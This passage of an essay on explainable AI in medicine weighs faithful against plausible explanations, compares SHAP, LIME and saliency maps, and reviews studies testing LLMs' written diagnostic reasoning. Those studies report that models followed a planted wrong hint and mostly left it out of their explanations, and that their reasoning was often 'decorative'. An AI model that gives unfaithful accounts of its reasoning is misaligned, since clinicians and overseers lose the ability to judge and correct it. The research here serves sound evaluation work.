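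Software can stop at the same point. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive LLM-supported diagnosis, one evaluator complained that an LLM had suggested tuberculosis "but did not inquire about relevant tests". In a fairer trial of abductive explanation, doctors would be told which test could distinguish the first hypothesis from the second and be able to order it. Evaluative AI would also let them add their own hypothesis, such as melanoma for the woman with the painful eye.

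The trial is also only an indirect test of narrative. A chain-of-thought explanation is the nearest thing to a narrative that researchers have compared with a list. It connects the findings and leads to one conclusion, but in the eye case it was a series of headed points, sorted by type of evidence. A narrative would have told the story of the woman's illness from her blindness onwards, and might have been easier to follow and harder to check part by part. Xu and colleagues found that fluent reasons for a single diagnosis helped lay people most when the AI was right and seemed to harm them most when it was wrong, but the radiologists in this trial saw only four wrong chain-of-thought explanations.

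So the trial gives designers a reason not to assume that a ranked list will keep doctors' minds open, but little reason to replace lists with stories. The paper also cites research showing that LLMs' explanations can misrepresent how the models reached an answer, and says that such explanations are little help in verifying a model's reasoning. This is in tension with its view that chain-of-thought works because doctors can assess the reasoning they see. But a radiologist can still judge whether years of blindness fit a melanoma, even if the explanation misrepresents how GPT-4 reached that answer.

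## Whether an explanation must report what the system did

Researchers disagree about how much it matters if an explanation misrepresents the system. Some argue that unfaithful explanations give doctors false grounds for trust, and that more plausible ones do more harm. Others reply that a doctor can check a hypothesis about a patient by examining the patient, whatever produced the hypothesis.

People disagree partly because they have different decisions in mind. Mrs Novak's doctor has to decide this morning whether she has pneumonia, and also how much weight to give the same software when it assesses the next patient.

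### The case against unfaithful explanations

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues distinguish two ways of making AI understandable. Developers can build a model simple enough for people to read, or they can keep a black box and add a simpler algorithm that imitates its outputs. The second algorithm is trained on the black box's predictions, not on what happened to patients. It can't match the black box perfectly, because then the two would be the same, so the reasons drawn from it may not be the ones behind the prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", because doctors feel that they understand the black box better when they do not.

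The point about imperfect copies is weaker than it seems, because an explanation of one output can leave out most of the model without being false, as formal abductive explanations do. But many popular methods don't guarantee that their explanations are true, and Babic and colleagues warn that a wrong explanation can obstruct an investigation after a mistake. Suppose Mrs Novak's alert was false and her attribution table wrongly gave most of the weight to her temperature. The hospital might replace its thermometers and leave the real cause, the program's use of culture orders, uncorrected.

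They make an exception for researchers who use approximations of a black box to generate testable hypotheses. They oppose a rule that medical AI must come with explanations before anyone can sell it.

Also in 2021, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised explanations of single outputs. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise their argument in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanation methods can help people study a model across many patients, but a user often cannot tell whether the explanation for one patient is sensible, and falls back on intuition. Suppose a saliency map highlights the lower part of Mrs Novak's right lung. Her doctor sees a faint shadow there and assumes that the model detected it too. But the model may have responded to a fold in her gown in the same place, and the map would look the same because it marks only the location.

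Cinà and colleagues reply that this is mainly a problem with images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, whereas each input in a health record has a clear meaning. If a method highlights a patient's weight and blood glucose, a clinician can consider whether those are sensible grounds for the prediction. That is true, but it makes faithfulness more important, because a doctor who finds glucose a sensible reason has learned nothing about the model if the model did not use glucose.

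One well-known test of saliency maps measured how well they locate disease, not whether they are faithful to the model. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a comparison of seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions that doctors diagnose from chest X-rays. The maps were consistently worse than the radiologists at locating the disease. This shows that doctors should not use the maps to find lesions, but the maps could still be faithful, because if a model relied on the wrong part of the image, a faithful map would highlight that part.

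*Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2025) helps to locate such errors by dividing an explanation into evidence, which is information taken from the model, and interpretation, which is the meaning people give that information. For example, many language models assign "attention weights" to the words they read. These weights are evidence. Researchers commonly interpreted a high weight to mean that the word was important to the output, until experiments undermined that interpretation.

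As one way to score an explanation's faithfulness, they suggest adding up its parts:

Φ = Σ εᵢ × φᵢ

Here εᵢ is how much the evidence bears on step *i* of the model's computation, and φᵢ is how accurately the interpretation describes that step. The formula does not include plausibility, so an explanation that convinces everyone can still score zero. Nobody has a general way to measure the formula's terms, so it is more a definition than a tool.

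Rizzo and colleagues treat an interpretation as a hypothesis about the model, which people may reach by abduction and then have to test. They think explanation methods usually go wrong by relying too much on intuition. People are used to explaining behaviour by beliefs and intentions, so "the program was worried about her breathing" sounds right whether or not her breathing affected the score. Designers should therefore first establish that an explanation is faithful to the model, then consider what users find intuitive when deciding how to present it. This is good advice for explaining a model, but it is no objection to a list of possible diagnoses unless someone presents the list as the model's reasoning.

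### The defence of post hoc explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that these explanations can help doctors even though they only approximate what a black box does. It also reports two studies that make this view harder to defend. In one, explanation methods produced reassuring explanations for untrained models. In the other, explanations containing no information led to about as much reported trust as real ones.

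They begin by pointing out, as London does, that experts' explanations often do not describe how the experts reached a judgement. People still rely on those explanations. The best objection is in a footnote to their paper. Suppose a manager rejects an upgrade to the company's systems, citing the budget, but is really afraid of losing influence. Lack of money might be a good reason to reject it, yet finding the money would not change the manager's mind. Similarly, if an explanation attributes an alert to Mrs Novak's fever when the culture order caused it, her doctor will wrongly expect the risk score to fall with her temperature.

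Hatherley and colleagues' evidence on accuracy is more direct. In a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with a black box's predictions alone. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment and the written explanations in Kayser and colleagues' study did not have these effects. If explanations reliably had them, few doctors would care whether the explanations were faithful. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that explanations help under some conditions, and say that researchers still need to find out which.

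They also borrow the philosopher Andrés Páez's argument that scientists learn from models and idealisations that are false. An underground map distorts distances, yet passengers use it to plan journeys. In 2021 Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its inputs changed. This may be the best argument in the paper, but it supports a modest kind of faithfulness rather than showing that faithfulness is unnecessary. The map works because it has the stations in the right order. Similarly, an explanation that lets a doctor predict what a program will do has described the program correctly in that respect.

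They also argue that explanations give clinicians evidence to justify their decisions, especially alongside the institutional explanations that Theunissen and Browning proposed. But the institutional explanations seem to provide most of the justification. If Mrs Novak's family asks why she received antibiotics, her doctor can mention her cough and the program's record with similar patients, and a chart that may not describe the program adds little to either.

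Hatherley and colleagues note that human explanations can also be biased and cause overconfidence, and ask why software should meet a higher standard. One answer is that the same misleading explanation can appear in every hospital that buys the software. Hatherley and colleagues think developers can reduce the risk, for example by making users wait 30 seconds for the AI's advice or by combining several explanations into one. Combining explanations makes sense only if the methods that produce them measure the same thing.

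### Explanation methods that disagree

Explanations often do not accurately report what the system did. Several recent papers, including *Position* (2026), cite Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues' finding that popular explanation methods frequently contradict one another. Newer medical studies compare SHAP with LIME, which makes small changes to a patient's data and fits a simple model to the results.

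The two methods agreed completely on the top three factors in *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, their top-five lists had between one and four factors in common, depending on the model and the stage of the disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* added a third method, which shuffles the values of one factor at a time among patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. The correlation between any two methods' rankings was at most 0.11, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

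*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) reports similar disagreement about text. A language model sorted medical abstracts by topic, and several methods picked out the words that mattered most. The overlap between SHAP's words and LIME's averaged 0.31, which is about what two lists of ten words would score if they shared five, since five of the 15 different words would be on both lists. SHAP overlapped even less with a method based on attention weights (0.19).

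*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that explanation methods often disagree because they calculate different quantities. Suppose a sepsis program adds 20 points for any temperature above 38 °C. One method compares Mrs Novak with an average patient and shows that her temperature of 38.7 °C matters a great deal. Another calculates how her score would change if her temperature rose by a tenth of a degree, and shows no effect. Both results are correct, but a doctor who sees either one under the heading "reasons for this alert" cannot tell which quantity it measures.

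When explanations disagree, a doctor can still examine the patient, as intensive care staff interviewed by Rahman and colleagues said they would. But the examination doesn't settle how much to trust the next alert.

Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that they are faithful either. SHAP and LIME both typically work by altering the inputs, so they can make the same mistake. A more direct test removes the parts of the images that a method ranks as most important, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. When Sara Hooker and colleagues did this in 2019, many popular methods did no better than choosing parts at random, according to *Position*.

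Models can also agree with one another for different reasons. In *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models' lung cancer predictions from CT scans had an agreement above 0.99, but their LIME explanations had an agreement below 0.26. Some of that gap may come from LIME itself, which can give different results when run twice. The explanations still provided a useful warning, because they showed that the models consistently relied on areas outside the lungs when they were wrong. A radiologist could notice that without knowing how LIME works, though the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment had similar warnings and mostly did not benefit.

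### Testing an LLM's written reasons

An LLM's written reasons contain no scores to compare. Researchers can instead change something that should matter and see whether the answer and the explanation change with it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* gives an example from a medical exam question:

1. The question describes a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o mini suspects DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicts a low level of parathyroid hormone. It names five reasons, including the baby's facial features and her heart defect.
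2. The researchers delete the jaw and palate from the question and ask again. The answer stays the same, so the model did not need those features.
3. They restore them and delete the heart defect. The model now predicts a sign of a blocked intestine, so the heart defect did affect its answer.
4. They repeat this for the other reasons and count how many of the deletions changed the answer.

Across six models and 150 questions, only 23.3% of the reasons passed this test. Symptoms had the lowest pass rate, at 19.2%. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared less than 9% of their reasons, so a doctor who asks two models may get the same diagnosis for almost entirely different reasons.

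The test is crude. If the baby's face and heart both point to DiGeorge syndrome, a careful doctor might also keep the diagnosis without one of those findings. Kyrimi and colleagues recognised this problem with removing findings one at a time. Reasons passed the test more often when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). The researchers suspect that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards, but wrong answers may be less stable, since an uncertain model may change its answer after any deletion.

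Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions. Each step of a model's reasoning had to quote the question, and the researchers blacked out one quoted passage at a time. About 10% of these deletions changed the answer. The researchers also report that deletions improved answers more often than they harmed them, but the first rate is a share of each model's 8 to 14 wrong answers, while the second is a share of its many right ones. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models after the deletions.

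Their other main test is stronger, because the researchers knew what had changed the answer. They added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct one. The models then chose that option 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its explanations. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did, so the reasons they gave for the wrong option usually left out the main cause of their choice. Such a blunt hint is unusual, and models may have learned to defer to users. But a referral letter that begins "probable pneumonia" could have a similar effect.

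The largest of these studies is by Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, who are not the team behind the dermatology experiment. They made small clinical changes to exam questions, such as altering the patient's age or turning "reports fever" into "does not report fever". In one case, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness. Llama 3.1, a small model from Meta, went on writing about the acute kind and gave the same answer. The table shows the results for the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read. (Two of the figures follow from the published ones by subtraction.)

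| | Answer changed | Answer stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the edit | 2.9% | 7.6% |
| Reasoning did not mention the edit | 16.6% | 72.9% |

Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The problem in the 72.9% is that the model described a patient who no longer matched the question, which an attentive doctor might notice. The 16.6% seem more worrying, because the edit changed the answer and the reasoning gave no sign of it. When an answer changed, the reasoning mentioned the edit only about 15% of the time.

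Xu, Gao and colleagues also cut or altered the models' reasoning and had the models continue from the damaged version. Accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 points for 11 of 14 models. However, the models still had the question, so they could have worked out the answer again. The researchers call such reasoning "decorative" because it does not cause the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what caused the answer. They accept that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the result, which is compatible with the defenders' position.

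The general pattern is more certain than the exact percentages. In *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of general reasoning models, one automated grading method rated 69.7% of explanations faithful and another rated 82.6% faithful. Most of the models in the medical studies are small or old by current standards, so the rates may be quite different for the models hospitals use now. All three medical studies also used multiple-choice questions, which let a model recognise the right answer among the options.

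### What a check at the bedside can show

A feature attribution has to be at least roughly faithful to what the system did to be useful, because it makes no claim about the patient that a doctor could check instead. A diagnostic hypothesis does make such a claim. If an X-ray and other tests show that Mrs Novak has pneumonia, she has it, even if the software that suggested it picked diseases at random. For the immediate decision about her care, then, the hypothesis doesn't have to report what the system did.

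Her doctor learns much less from the result about the next patient. Suppose the doctor thinks the software is equally likely to be good, naming the right disease 80% of the time, or mediocre, naming it 60% of the time. One confirmed diagnosis raises the probability that it is good only from 50% to 57%. Ten in a row would raise it to about 95%. So checks on patients can eventually justify trust in a system without any faithful explanation, but the doctor is then relying on its track record, as London recommends.

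A program's track record is evidence only about patients similar to those it has already assessed. Imagine two programs that suggest pneumonia for Mrs Novak, one because of her cough and breathing and the other because a colleague ordered a blood culture. An X-ray confirms the diagnosis, and both programs may do well for months. The second will fail on a patient whom no colleague has yet examined. The doctor could foresee this from a faithful explanation, but a merely plausible one would cite the cough and breathing for both programs.

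Narratives are harder to check than lists, because only some of their claims are about things a doctor can observe. Nobody saw Mrs Novak inhale anything. An X-ray can provide evidence that she did, but other pneumonias can look similar, and no test can show that she would have stayed well if she had not vomited. Confirming the parts that are easy to check may also make the rest seem more credible than it is.

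A doctor at the bedside also cannot check what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the colleague on the night shift wrote "probably pneumonia" in the notes, and an LLM followed that suggestion but cited only the fever, the cough and the fast breathing. Examining Mrs Novak would confirm all three, but her doctor would not learn that the LLM took the diagnosis from the colleague's note.
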